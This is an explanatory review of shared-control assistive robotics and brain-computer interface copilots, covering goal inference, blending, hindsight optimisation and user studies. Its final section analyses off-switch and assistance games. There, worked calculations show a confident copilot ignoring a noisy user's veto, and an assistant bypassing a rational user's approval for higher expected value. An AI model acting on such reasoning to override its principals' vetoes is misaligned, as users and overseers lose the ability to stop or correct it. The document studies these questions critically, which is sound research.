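Designers can also measure beta. In calibration trials they know the target, so they can choose the value that makes the user's pushes most probable. But a value measured in the morning, when the user is rested, may be too high by evening.

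### Getting the list of goals from a camera

Many earlier systems needed someone to enter the possible goals beforehand. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds them with a depth camera on the robot's wrist. An off-the-shelf vision program counts the objects, and a clustering program divides the three-dimensional points in the image into that many groups. The centre of each group becomes a candidate goal. "Zero-shot" means that the system needs no demonstrations or training for the particular scene.

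Their system then scores each candidate with a simple formula instead of a full Bayesian update:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement with the user's command + 0.7 × exp(−distance from the gripper)

The researchers chose the weights after a small pilot study. The formula uses only the current command and gripper position, so it cannot accumulate evidence from earlier commands, although the position partly reflects them. It also favours nearby objects, whether or not the user wants them.

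In a task with two objects, 18 participants worked significantly faster with this system than with a joystick alone. Their times were within about 10% of those with a system that had the exact object positions in advance. However, the camera located only the objects to pick up, and both systems already had the places to put them down.

A goal includes an action as well as an object, since someone who moves a jar of pasta may want to pour it, put it down or hand it to somebody. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to list plausible combinations of an action and an object. For example, the list leaves out putting something down when the gripper is empty. The model then picks the most likely goal from the list, using recent images and the gripper's movements. The system makes this choice several times in parallel while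 the user keeps steering. It offers help only if enough of the answers agree, and takes over only if the user accepts with a key press.

Thirteen able-bodied participants used it for tasks with several steps, such as fetching items from a shelf or getting through a door. They succeeded 89% of the time on average, compared with 76% when steering without help. Two older inference methods did much worse than no help. The one that chose goals by how close they were had a success rate of 40%, and the one that used Bayesian updates had a rate of 45%.

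These results don't show that Bayes' rule is unsuitable. The Bayesian method in the user study inferred the goal from the distance between the gripper and each object. In one recorded example, the gripper passed near a box of sweetener, and the older methods predicted that the user wanted to pour pasta into it, while CASPER chose the pan. The Bayesian method lacked a prior that pasta usually goes into pans, which a vision-language model could supply. With that prior, an unusual goal, such as storing dry pasta in an empty sweetener box, would take more evidence to establish.

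Agreement between the model's answers does not give the probability that they are right. All the answers come from one model looking at the same images, so they can share a mistake. Still, when Liu and colleagues removed the agreement check, the rate of wrong predictions rose, however much of the user's steering the model had seen. Accuracy also improved as the model saw more steering, but the gains levelled off after about 100 time steps.

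### Making the next command more informative

An assistant can also change the situation so that the user's next command distinguishes the possible goals better. Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart, and the gripper is 60 cm back from the midpoint between them. The directions from the gripper to the cups differ by only 19 degrees. At β = 1, a push straight at the left cup raises its probability from 50% to 51%. If the gripper first moves forward until it is 5 cm from the midpoint, the directions differ by 127 degrees, and the same kind of push raises the probability to 83%. In this case, the move also brings the gripper closer to both cups.

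Gopinath and Argall applied this idea to the control modes of their joystick and head switches, because movements in some modes reveal more about the goal than movements in others. Their program simulates a movement in both directions along each dimension and predicts how probable each goal would then be. It scores a movement highly if it would make one goal much more probable than the others, adds up the scores for the dimensions in each mode, and switches to the mode with the highest total. The user then steers as usual.

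In a pilot study with eight people, this significantly reduced the number of button presses. It helped more with more limited devices and harder tasks. Participants decided when to ask for a switch and mostly asked early in a trial, when the system still had little evidence about the goal.

In *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath (2022) extended the idea from switching modes to moving the robot. He replaced the earlier hand-designed score with one based on mutual information, which measures how much the next command should reduce uncertainty about the goal on average. In a simulated navigation task, the user and the assistant took turns, and before the user's turn the assistant could move the robot to a nearby position where the next command would be most informative. However, the user may not understand why the robot moved,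 and may spend the next command undoing the move if it looks like a wrong guess.

### Estimating goals from sparse brain commands

In *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation*, Muraoka, Aoki and colleagues (2024) simulated the slow and often mistaken commands of a brain-computer interface. Users could give one command a second, choosing from four directions, eight directions or any direction, depending on the version. In the four- and eight-direction versions, the software replaced up to 30% of the commands with wrong ones.

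Their system treats every position the robot could reach as a possible goal. For each position, it works out which way a user going there would steer around the obstacles and compares this with the actual command. The probability falls exponentially with the mismatch. The system multiplies these probabilities over a fixed number of recent commands, so one wrong command has limited influence. A neural network approximates the calculation for the whole map, because calculating it exactly for each position would be too slow.

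Many positions often have almost the same probability, because a command such as "go forwards" fits everything straight ahead. The system therefore picks the nearest of the most probable positions, which commits the robot to less than a point at the far end of the room would. With this assistance, the robot had significantly fewer collisions, both in simulation and when ten participants steered it through a mock home. The participants' routes also became shorter, especially when the commands were coarse and noisy. None of these tests used recorded brain activity, and real decoding errors may come in runs instead of independently.

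*Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* (Vanacker, Millán and colleagues, 2007), an older experiment with real EEG, put the prior on the command itself. Two able-bodied beginners steered a simulated wheelchair. Twice a second, the EEG decoder gave probabilities for "forward", "left" and "right". The system used a simulated laser scanner to find openings wide enough for the wheelchair, then multiplied the decoder's probability for each command by that command's prior probability given the openings. At a junction with openings ahead and to the left, "forward" and "left" each had a prior of 0.5 and "right" had a prior of zero, because a wall blocked that side.

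The filter helped most when decoding was poor. On the second day, one participant reached the destination within four minutes in 80% of sessions with the filter and 40% without it. By the fifth day, with better decoding, the figures were 60% with the filter and 100% without. These percentages are imprecise because there seem to have been only about ten sessions a day. But the reversal makes sense, because a prior adds little when decoding is good and can still cause errors when it is wrong. The system could have given the scanner less weight if it had accounted for the decoder's improvement.

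### When the true goal is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, so one of them can become very likely even if none is right. Suppose the user in the earlier example wants a fourth cup that is directly in line with the push but that the camera missed. Ten pushes still bring the belief in cup A to 95%. The pushes point slightly to one side of A, but the model treats this as ordinary imprecision.

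Belsare and colleagues tested this problem by putting the target behind and between two other objects and telling one version of the assistant only about those two. The robot kept steering towards one or the other while users tried to push past them. One participant complained, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" People did significantly worse with this assistance than with the joystick alone, and rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.6 for the joystick. None of the 18 participants preferred it. The study shows that assistance based on an incomplete list can be worse than none, but not how often this happens, because the researchers designed the task to be easy by joystick and difficult for such an assistant.

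The camera-based version found the target and avoided the problem. But a camera can miss objects too, especially in poor lighting, and some goals, such as waving to someone or pushing clutter aside, are not objects. Liu and colleagues' system cannot represent a goal like following a precise path or moving in a certain style.

Another remedy is to add a "something else" entry to the list, under which every direction of push is equally likely. Suppose the list contains two cups and this entry, all with equal priors, and the user makes three pushes that each have a cosine of −0.5 to both cups. At β = 1, the probability of "something else" rises from one third to 82%, and the assistant can hold back. But this would not help with the missing fourth cup in line with the push, because those pushes fit cup A better than they fit a random direction, so the probability of "something else" would fall.

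### When the user changes goal or misreads the machine

The basic update treats the goal as fixed. In the earlier example with two blocks, ten "left" commands would make the system almost certain that the man wants the red block. If he then changed his mind, ten "right" commands would only bring the belief back to even odds.

Baker and colleagues considered models in which goals can change. In their example, a woman walking down the street suddenly stops and runs back the other way. She may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand and set off for the next place. An observer who assumes she has a single fixed goal would have to explain the turn as erratic behaviour.

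To allow for this, the system can assume a small chance that the goal changes before each command. If that chance is 5% in the example with the blocks, ten "left" commands raise the belief in red to 96%, and three "right" commands then lower it to 40%. But three decoding errors in a row would lower it just as much. If the decoder is right 70% of the time, any given three commands will all be wrong about 3% of the time. Using a fixed number of recent commands, as Muraoka and colleagues did, has a similar benefit and drawback.

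Users can also misunderstand how the machine works. Vanacker and colleagues did not explain their filter to participants and sometimes switched it on or off without telling them. Without the filter, participants learned to turn around in a corridor if they were facing the wrong way. With it on, this became difficult, because the filter was based on the assumption that people want to keep moving forward and discarded many turning commands. Giving every command at least a small prior probability would let strong EEG evidence overcome the prior, which is impossible if the prior is zero.

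Participants also used the wheelchair's collision avoidance in a way its designers had not planned. They sometimes let the wheelchair drive towards a wall because it would slow down, which gave them more time to choose a direction. A system might infer from this movement that they wanted something near the wall. Commands could also arrive late, since participants needed time to switch from one mental task to another. A "right" command meant for one corridor could reach the system after the wheelchair had passed that corridor, and would then look like evidence that the user wanted the next one. The behaviour model therefore has to describe how people use the particular device, including what they believe about it.

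### Separating goals from errors

Every method so far assumes that users generally try to get what they want. Suppose a woman always pushes towards cup A. She might want cup A, or she might want to avoid it and make the worst choice every time. The exponential model gives her pushes the same probability under both explanations, because β times the score is unchanged if both switch sign. Designers rule out the second explanation by assuming that β is positive, which no number of pushes can confirm.

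Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. For any reward function, one can choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

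Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out such contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and by this measure several absurd explanations are very simple. The person might want nothing at all and just happen to behave this way, or might want to do exactly what they do at every moment. Both explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing the signs of a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

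They further argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. They present this part as a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

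A less extreme version of the problem can affect an assistive arm. Suppose a man wants the cup straight ahead, but weakness in his hand makes every push go 30 degrees to the right, toward another cup. At β = 1, the system gives the wrong cup a probability of 79% after ten pushes from the same place and 94% after twenty. The estimate gets worse with more pushes because the bias is consistent, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out. From these pushes alone, the system can't tell him apart from someone with a steady hand who wants the cup on the right.

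A few calibration trials could separate the two. If someone asks him to reach for a particular cup, the system can measure the 30-degree error and correct for it afterwards. This assumes he was trying to reach the requested cup, which his behaviour alone cannot establish. Researchers make the same assumption when they label training data for a decoder.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see "no reason for despair". They hope a few assumptions about people's goals and planning, and enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest. They point out that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. An assistive arm can use strong assumptions because it usually has a short list of objects and its designers know a good deal about how users make errors. The possible goals behind a typed request to a language model are much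 more open-ended.

Gopinath gives a practical example of such an assumption. His model distinguishes the command a user means to give from the physical action they perform on the device. It includes a probability for each kind of slip, such as sucking on a breath-controlled switch when they meant to blow. The assistant can then correct an unlikely input as a probable slip instead of taking it as evidence of a new goal. In a navigation task, these corrections significantly improved completion times and success rates, and reduced the number of mode switches. They depend on the slip probabilities being right for the person using the device. If the probabilities are too high, the assistant will sometimes "correct" a command the user meant to give.

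## Sharing control between the user and the copilot

Once the copilot has estimated how likely each goal is, it has to choose a movement. One method, called blending, picks the most likely goal, works out a command that leads there, and mixes that command with the user's. Another, hindsight optimisation, considers every possible goal and chooses the movement with the lowest expected loss. The choice of method matters most early on, when the user has given few commands and several goals are still plausible.

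### Blending the two commands

Blending uses the weighted formula given earlier, in which the copilot's command has weight α and the user's command has weight 1 − α. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, pointed out that many older kinds of robot assistance are special cases of this formula. For example, if a robot takes over completely once it gets close to an object, α jumps from 0 to 1. They proposed that α should depend on the copilot's confidence in its prediction. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they concluded that it should also depend on the particular user.

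The probability of the leading goal can serve as the measure of confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa also suggested a simpler one based on distance:

confidence = 1 − (distance to the predicted goal / D), with a minimum of zero

Here D is the distance beyond which the copilot has no confidence. If D is 40 cm, the confidence is 75% when the hand is 10 cm from the predicted cup. Confidence is easy to calculate this way, but the copilot's own movements can raise it. If the arm drifts towards the wrong cup, the distance shrinks, and the copilot gets a larger share of control to continue in that direction.

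### When a confident guess is wrong

In the earlier example with three cups, three identical pushes gave cup A a probability of 70%, cup B 29% and cup C 1%. Suppose the user wants C, which is behind the gripper and to the other side, and the pushes were decoding errors. The user sees the arm heading for A and pulls straight back from it.

The table assumes that α equals the probability of the leading cup, that both commands have the same speed, and that the arm moves too little to change the directions to the cups. Beta is still 1.

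| | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C | Movement of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first pull | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.06 | Towards A at 29% of full speed |
| After the second pull | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.28 | Away from A at 4% of full speed |
| After the third pull | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.70 | Roughly towards C at nearly full speed |

On the first pull, the arm keeps moving towards A although the user is pulling the other way. On the second, the two commands nearly cancel out and the arm almost stops. C takes the lead only on the third. At one command a second, the user would spend two seconds pulling against the copilot.

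A wrong guess between neighbouring cups is less dramatic but can last longer. If the user wants B, pushes straight at B also fit A quite well, so it takes nine pushes from the same place before the copilot's estimate favours B. Meanwhile, the arm moves at close to full speed in a direction between the two cups, and the user may not notice at first that the copilot has the wrong goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa worked out when blending brings the arm to a standstill. The copilot's command must point directly against the user's, and if it is k times as fast, the copilot's share α must equal 1 / (k + 1), which is one half at equal speeds. They proved that the user can always escape by giving a different command, unless the copilot counters every possible command in this way or has full control and holds still. But the proof covers only standstills. A copilot with a share near 100% could keep driving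 towards the wrong cup, and the user could stop it only by changing its prediction.

The researchers also tested how much control to give the copilot. Eight students guided a robot arm by moving their own arms in front of a tracking camera, and had to grasp the farther of two objects. A "timid" copilot took more control as its confidence grew but never took over fully, while an "aggressive" one took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers produced wrong guesses by having the copilot always predict the nearest object, and right ones by giving it the target.

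Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong guess added about 30 seconds. When the guess was wrong, participants were significantly faster with the timid copilot. When the guess was right and the object was hard to reach, every participant was faster with the aggressive copilot. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that the aggressive copilot would be more efficient overall if it was wrong less than 16% of the time. This estimate comes from eight people and one pair of copilots, so it is a rough guide at best.

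Strong help also made the goal harder to predict, because participants moved less precisely when the copilot had most of the control. A designer who measures prediction accuracy under manual control may therefore overestimate the accuracy with the copilot on.

### Choosing the lowest expected cost

Blending commits the copilot to one goal, so designers often hold back its help until that goal is fairly certain. This can leave users without help for a long time, as in the feeding experiment described earlier. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, designed a copilot that can help without picking a goal. It scores each possible action by its average cost over all the goals, weighted by their probabilities:

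expected cost of an action = Σ P(g) · Q(action, g)

The sum runs over every goal g. Here the value function Q gives an action's expected future cost rather than reward, so lower is better. Javdani and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the copilot's movement and the user's command. The copilot therefore departs from the command only when it expects this to reduce the future cost by more than the penalty.

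In the three-cup example, the probabilities after a single push are 50% for A, 37% for B and 12% for C. A copilot that waits for 60% confidence would do nothing yet. If the cost is the distance left to travel, and we ignore the penalty, hindsight optimisation would move the arm in a direction between A and B. Each centimetre of movement would bring it 0.99 cm closer to A and 0.94 cm closer to B, but take it 0.90 cm further from C. The expected reduction in distance is 0.74 cm, compared with 0.73 cm for heading straight for A, so most of the advantage over waiting comes from starting early.

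The advantage is greatest when the same movement helps with every possible goal. If the gripper is high above the table, for example, lowering it may help with every cup, and the copilot can do so before the user gives any command. When the gripper is directly between two equally likely cups, no movement helps with both, so the copilot has to wait for the user to favour one. Its help then increases with its confidence in that goal, much as under blending.

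Hindsight optimisation still depends on the belief being accurate. After the three mistaken pushes in the example, C has a probability of only 1%, so it hardly affects the average. The copilot would again move between A and B, and a user who wanted C would have to pull against it.

The system must also estimate the user's goal from the user's commands alone, as Javdani and colleagues did. If it treated the arm's path as evidence, it would count its own assistance as a sign of what the user wanted and raise the probability of the goal it already rated most likely.

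### Why the copilot never acts just to learn the goal

Finding the best action under uncertainty normally requires planning for everything the system might learn later, which takes far too much computation for an arm that has to respond immediately. Hindsight optimisation avoids this by evaluating each action as if the system will know the true goal after the next step, so it only has to solve an ordinary planning problem for each goal and average the results. But this also means the copilot's planning gives no value to actions that would help identify the goal, because it assumes the goal will become known anyway.

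Hindsight optimisation undervalues actions that reveal the user's goal, because it scores each action as if the goal were about to become known anyway. Suppose an arm is 30 cm from each of two equally likely cups, and a detour that adds 2 cm to the trip would make the user's next push show for certain which cup they want. Without the detour, the arm would go the wrong way half the time and waste 20 cm each time it did. The detour is therefore worth taking, since it adds 2 cm but saves an average of 10 cm. Hindsight optimisation instead estimates the trip at 32 cm with the detour and 30 cm without it for either cup, so it rejects the detour whatever the probabilities. It rejects a pause to ask the user a question for the same reason.

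Javdani and colleagues considered this acceptable, and in some ways an advantage. They assumed that users give input continuously, so the system can learn the goal without actively seeking information, and they expected people to find constant questions frustrating. The method also never opposes the user merely to see how they react. These reasons are strongest for a joystick, which can provide many commands a second. With a single switch or a slow EEG interface, the next command may take seconds to arrive and may be wrong, so an informative move like those Gopinath studied could be worthwhile.

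### Comparing the two methods

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with blending in ten people who had experience in robotics but had not used either system. Participants steered an arm with two joysticks, one for horizontal movement and one for height, and picked up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. They were significantly faster and gave significantly less input with hindsight optimisation, but they tended to prefer blending.

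The results don't show how much of the gain came from averaging over the goals. The blending copilot measured confidence by distance and gave no help at the starting position, whereas the other copilot helped from the start. Blending based on the probability of each goal might have started helping sooner and reduced the difference in performance.

The experiment also showed a weakness in the behaviour model, which assumed that people choose commands without taking the assistance into account. Some participants let the copilot do most of the steering and gave only small corrections. One gave no input along one horizontal axis, because the copilot's movement along it always brought the arm closer to all three objects. A system designed for people who steer the whole way could misinterpret such sparse corrections. Other participants often opposed the copilot's movements even when it had predicted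 the right object, which suggests that they wanted to take a different route to it.

### Trials with implanted electrodes

Two early studies tested blending with the same two people with tetraplegia, who controlled a robot arm through implanted electrodes: *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) and *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016). Some of the studies' sessions also overlap, so they do not provide independent evidence.

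The first participant was a 54-year-old woman with electrodes in her motor cortex. She had once controlled up to ten dimensions of movement, but 31 months after surgery her signals had deteriorated and she could control only four: three directions and the opening and closing of the hand. The second was a 28-year-old man who also had unreliable control of four dimensions. His movements were probably harder to decode because his electrodes were in areas behind the motor cortex, including the one that processes touch.

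The copilot used a camera to recognise objects from a library, where the researchers had stored suitable hand positions for grasping each object. Around each position they defined a cone 25 cm long. The user had full control of the hand's movement outside the cone, but inside it the copilot's share of control rose along an S-shaped curve as the hand neared the grasping position. With the settings Downey and colleagues report, that share was about 1% at the outer end, 75% halfway in and 99.9% at the grasping position.

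The user still had to give the command to close the hand, and could regain full control by moving the hand out of the cone. But with only 0.1% of the control, a user could hardly move the hand anywhere. Muelling and colleagues therefore describe a rule that raised the user's share of control when the user's command differed greatly from the copilot's.

The main test was part of a standard assessment of arm function. Participants had two minutes to pick up a cube and put it on a raised platform, and the researchers did not tell them whether the copilot was on. In a second test, the man had one minute to lift one of two cubes that stood 10 cm apart. The researchers told him which cube to lift but did not tell the copilot. Downey and colleagues report these results:

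| Task | Participant | Successes with the copilot | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cube to the platform | Woman | 28 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Move a cube to the platform | Man | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Lift the requested cube | Man | 22 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

In the woman's successful trials, the copilot helped most before the grasp. The hand typically travelled 0.70 m before her first attempt to grasp the cube, compared with 2.04 m without help. Once she was carrying the cube, the hand travelled a similar distance with or without the copilot. Without the copilot, the hand often knocked the cube away, so steadying the hand at the last moment helped a great deal even when the goal was obvious.

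The test with two cubes is better evidence of whether the copilot could infer a goal. With the copilot, the man lifted the wrong cube only once in 24 trials. In a similar test by Muelling and colleagues, he grasped the right block in 32 of 36 trials. Only one of the four failures came from a wrong inference. In two others he pushed the block out of reach, and in the remaining one he couldn't lift the arm afterwards. These are good results for such a noisy signal, but the copilot had to choose between only two objects.

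Better inference would not have fixed every problem. The man never moved the largest cube, which was 10 cm wide, with or without the copilot. In another task, the woman had two minutes to move a block across the workspace as many times as she could, and an experimenter put it back after each transfer. The copilot made little difference in the first session, partly because the arm blocked the camera's view. In the second, the researchers asked her to wait until the camera had detected the block, and she made four and seven transfers with the copilot, compared with one and none without it.

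### The UCLA cursor copilot

The UCLA team applied the copilot idea to EEG. In early 2024, the paralysed man and three healthy participants each completed five sessions using the decoder described earlier.

In the cursor task, eight targets lay in a circle about 8 cm from the centre of the screen. A participant had 24 seconds to reach a target and had to hold the cursor on it for half a second. The hold matters because a noisy decoder may get the cursor to a target but fail to keep it there.

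The cursor copilot was a neural network that kept information over time, so its response could depend on earlier movements as well as the current one. The researchers trained it for 1.2 million steps with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that, with the copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate and the healthy participants at 2.1 times theirs. An earlier version of the paper, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, gave a maximum gain of 4.3 times. Because these ratios measure improvement, someone with a larger ratio may still hit far fewer targets. For example, going from one target a minute to 3.9 is a larger ratio than going from six to 12.6.

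Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* applies the almost fourfold gain to tasks such as moving a cursor or operating a robot arm, but the 3.9 figure comes from the cursor. The paralysed participant had no successes with the arm without the copilot, so his improvement on that task can't be expressed as a multiple.

### The UCLA arm copilot

The participant's decoded commands set a horizontal velocity for the arm. A vision program used images from a tripod-mounted camera to locate the blocks on the table and the crosses that marked where to put them, given the text prompts "small cube" and "cross". Locating them took about 0.4 seconds. The researchers note that the program can find other objects in the same way. Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) reports that the researchers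 expect models that generalise better to make the copilot better at inferring what users want.

The final version of the copilot automatically picked up an available block as soon as the arm came within 2.54 cm (one inch) of the block's centre. It put the block down when the arm came within an inch of a cross. After each action, it waited at least five seconds before starting another, so it couldn't immediately pick up a block it had just put down.

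With this rule, the user doesn't have to hold the arm still or give a separate command to grasp, either of which would be difficult by EEG. But the rule treats the arm's position as the user's decision. Neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 cm apart, which left a gap of at least 7 cm between the circles where the arm would grasp. If the arm strayed into the wrong circle, it would pick up the wrong block, even if the user was only moving it past.

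Downey and colleagues criticised an earlier system for grasping automatically when the hand came near an object, without trying to identify the user's intention or letting them stop the grasp. Their own participants could give a command to close the hand, which made this drawback avoidable. Letting users choose a goal directly also reduces how much information their signal must carry. Al-Bander describes newer work that supports both direct control and high-level goals, and reports that more autonomy reduced users' workload without making them less accurate or efficient.

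### Ten successes in 32, or 93%

The UCLA study produced two very different success rates for the paralysed participant using the arm, because it used two tasks. In the first, he had to move a single block to a single cross. A trial ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement, so he couldn't correct a wrong placement. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* gives the number of successes for all four participants:

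| Participant | With the copilot | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed | 10 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Healthy, first | 25 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy, second | 8 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Healthy, third | 30 of 32 | 12 of 32 |

Four blocks and four crosses were on the table. If the copilot had picked one of each at random, it would have been right one time in 16, or about twice in 32 trials. Ten successes are therefore good evidence that the participant's commands influenced the result. He still failed in more than two thirds of the trials, and the counts don't show how many failures came from the decoder and how many from the copilot.

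The 93% figure comes from the second task, in which he had to move four blocks to four crosses in a given order. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* calls it a success rate but doesn't define what counts as a success. Judging by the arithmetic, it probably means that 26 of the 28 blocks in his seven sequences ended up in the right place. It can't be the share of sequences he completed, because six out of seven would be 86%.

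The second task was more forgiving. Participants who put a block on the wrong cross could pick it up again and move it, and the paralysed participant had more time. He took about six and a half minutes to move four blocks, or nearly 100 seconds a block, so at that pace he would often have run out of time in the first task. His 93% therefore means that he could usually get the blocks to the right places eventually, whereas the 10 of 32 measures his success at the first attempt under a time limit.

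### Errors under the first grasping rule

In four of the paralysed participant's seven sequences, the copilot used an earlier rule that also tried to infer which object he wanted. The arm still had to be within 2.54 cm of a block or cross, but that object also had to have the highest score of those available. The score combined the distance to the object with the angle between the object's direction and the decoded direction of movement.

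The formula in the supplement multiplies the displacement to the object by this angle. Taken literally, it would give the highest scores to objects that were far away and off to the side. That would make the rule nearly useless, so the researchers probably didn't use exactly this formula. The rule was presumably meant to prevent a grasp when the arm was only passing over one object on its way to another.

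The supplement records three errors under this rule. Twice, the arm entered the circle around a cross but failed to put the block down, with time differences of 18.4 and 10.7 seconds. Once, it picked up a wrong block instead of the correct next one, with a time difference of 5.3 seconds. The researchers did not adjust the results for these errors, since the errors had only made performance look worse.

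The copilot twice withheld help from a user who had already steered to the right place, and it overrode the user when it made the wrong grasp. The direction decoded from EEG can fluctuate a good deal from moment to moment, so a rule that relies on it can block a correct action even when the arm is in the right position. The later rule removed this problem by ignoring direction, but it also no longer protected against grasping a block as the arm moved past it. The supplement doesn't compare error rates under the two rules, and a comparison based on only seven sequences would mean little.

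## When the system should give way to the user

A copilot will sometimes guess the wrong goal, and the user may then try to stop it. With a noisy interface, some stop signals will also be mistakes, so obeying every one may not be the best rule. In theorists' models of this problem as a game between a person and a machine, the best choice depends on how confident the machine is and how reliable the person's signals are.

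### A reward that only the user knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goal. The person knows this goal, but the machine starts with only a prior over the possible goals. If the person wants coffee, the machine earns reward when the person gets coffee, so learning what the person wants can help it earn more reward.

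The person also has a reason to make their goal clear. In one example, a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and a machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, they would make two staples. If they did that here, a machine that started with every preference equally likely, and assumed that people make what they value most, would produce 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their two items are worth 0.02 less, but the machine can infer that they are nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50.

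### The off-switch argument

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the assistance game to a single decision. The machine has a plan that is worth U to the user, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the plan and let the user veto it. An informed user who never makes mistakes allows the plan only when U is positive, so deferring to this user is worth max(U, 0). On average, this is at least as good as the best the machine could do alone:

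E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the machine's belief. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than either U or zero, so its average can't be less than E[U] or zero. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine's belief gives some probability to the plan helping and some to it doing harm.

Suppose a plan is worth +10 if the copilot has the goal right and −20 if not. The table shows the average value of each choice. An error rate of 20% means the user's signal blocks 20% of good plans and allows 20% of bad ones.

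| | Plan is good with probability 0.6 | Plan is good with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect user | 6 | 9 |
| Defer, with 20% of signals wrong | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Defer, with 45% of signals wrong | −0.3 | 4.05 |

In the first column, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A perfect user blocks every bad plan, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. With 20% of signals wrong, good plans contribute 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 and bad plans that get through subtract 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.6, for a total of 3.2. Deferring is best until about 43% of signals are wrong, after which the copilot should do nothing.

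The argument leaves out the time and effort that consulting the user takes. At a probability of 0.9, deferring to a perfect user gains only 2 compared with acting, so asking isn't worth it if the burden on the user outweighs that gain. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the system therefore learns when to ask and when to act alone, to spare the user unnecessary interventions.

### When a confident system overrides a noisy user

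In the second column, acting is worth 7 and deferring to a user who errs 20% of the time is worth 6.8, so by its own calculation the copilot should ignore this user. Even after a veto, Bayes' rule leaves a 69% probability that the plan is good, so acting on it is still worth about +0.8 on average.

The more confident the copilot is, the more reliable the user's signals must be to overrule it. When it gives its guess a probability of 0.9, it overrides users whose signals are wrong more than 18% of the time. At 0.95 the limit is 9.5%, and at 0.99 it is 2%. At 0.9, someone with a hand switch that errs 5% of the time could therefore still overrule the copilot, but someone using the 70%-accurate decoder from the earlier two-block example could not, even if they knew just as well what they wanted.

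When a user's signals are weak, a copilot relies more on its prior, which reflects what other users usually want. It could become confident because of that prior and then dismiss this user's veto because their signals are noisy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend some overrides with the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They add that this reasoning clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. But their calculation depends only on how closely the veto tracks the plan's value, so it doesn't distinguish a decoding error from an error of judgement.

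They also assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If a user wrongly vetoes the +10 plan 20% of the time, their model implies that the same user wrongly allows the −20 plan only 6% of the time. When the probability that the plan is the +10 one is 0.9, deferring is then worth 7.08, slightly more than acting. The assumption may fit someone choosing carefully, but an EEG decoder is no more accurate when a mistake would be serious.

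A second signal can help. If the copilot detects two vetoes and their errors are independent, the probability that the plan is good falls from 90% to 36%, and the copilot should stop. Going ahead unless it detects two vetoes is worth 7.92 on average, more than always going ahead or stopping after one veto. However, bad plans then get through 36% of the time, compared with 20% when one veto is enough to stop, and the second veto adds little information if a loose electrode caused both.

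### When the user cannot see what the system sees

A user can make perfect decisions and still lack information that the system has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files that suits either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. The assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the user knows which version the computer has. All four combinations are equally likely.

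| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user should approve only on the new version, and this arrangement is worth 1 on average. The assistant can raise that average to 1.75 by running the old code without asking and waiting for approval only when it has the new code. The best strategy therefore sometimes bypasses the user's veto, even when the user is perfectly rational.

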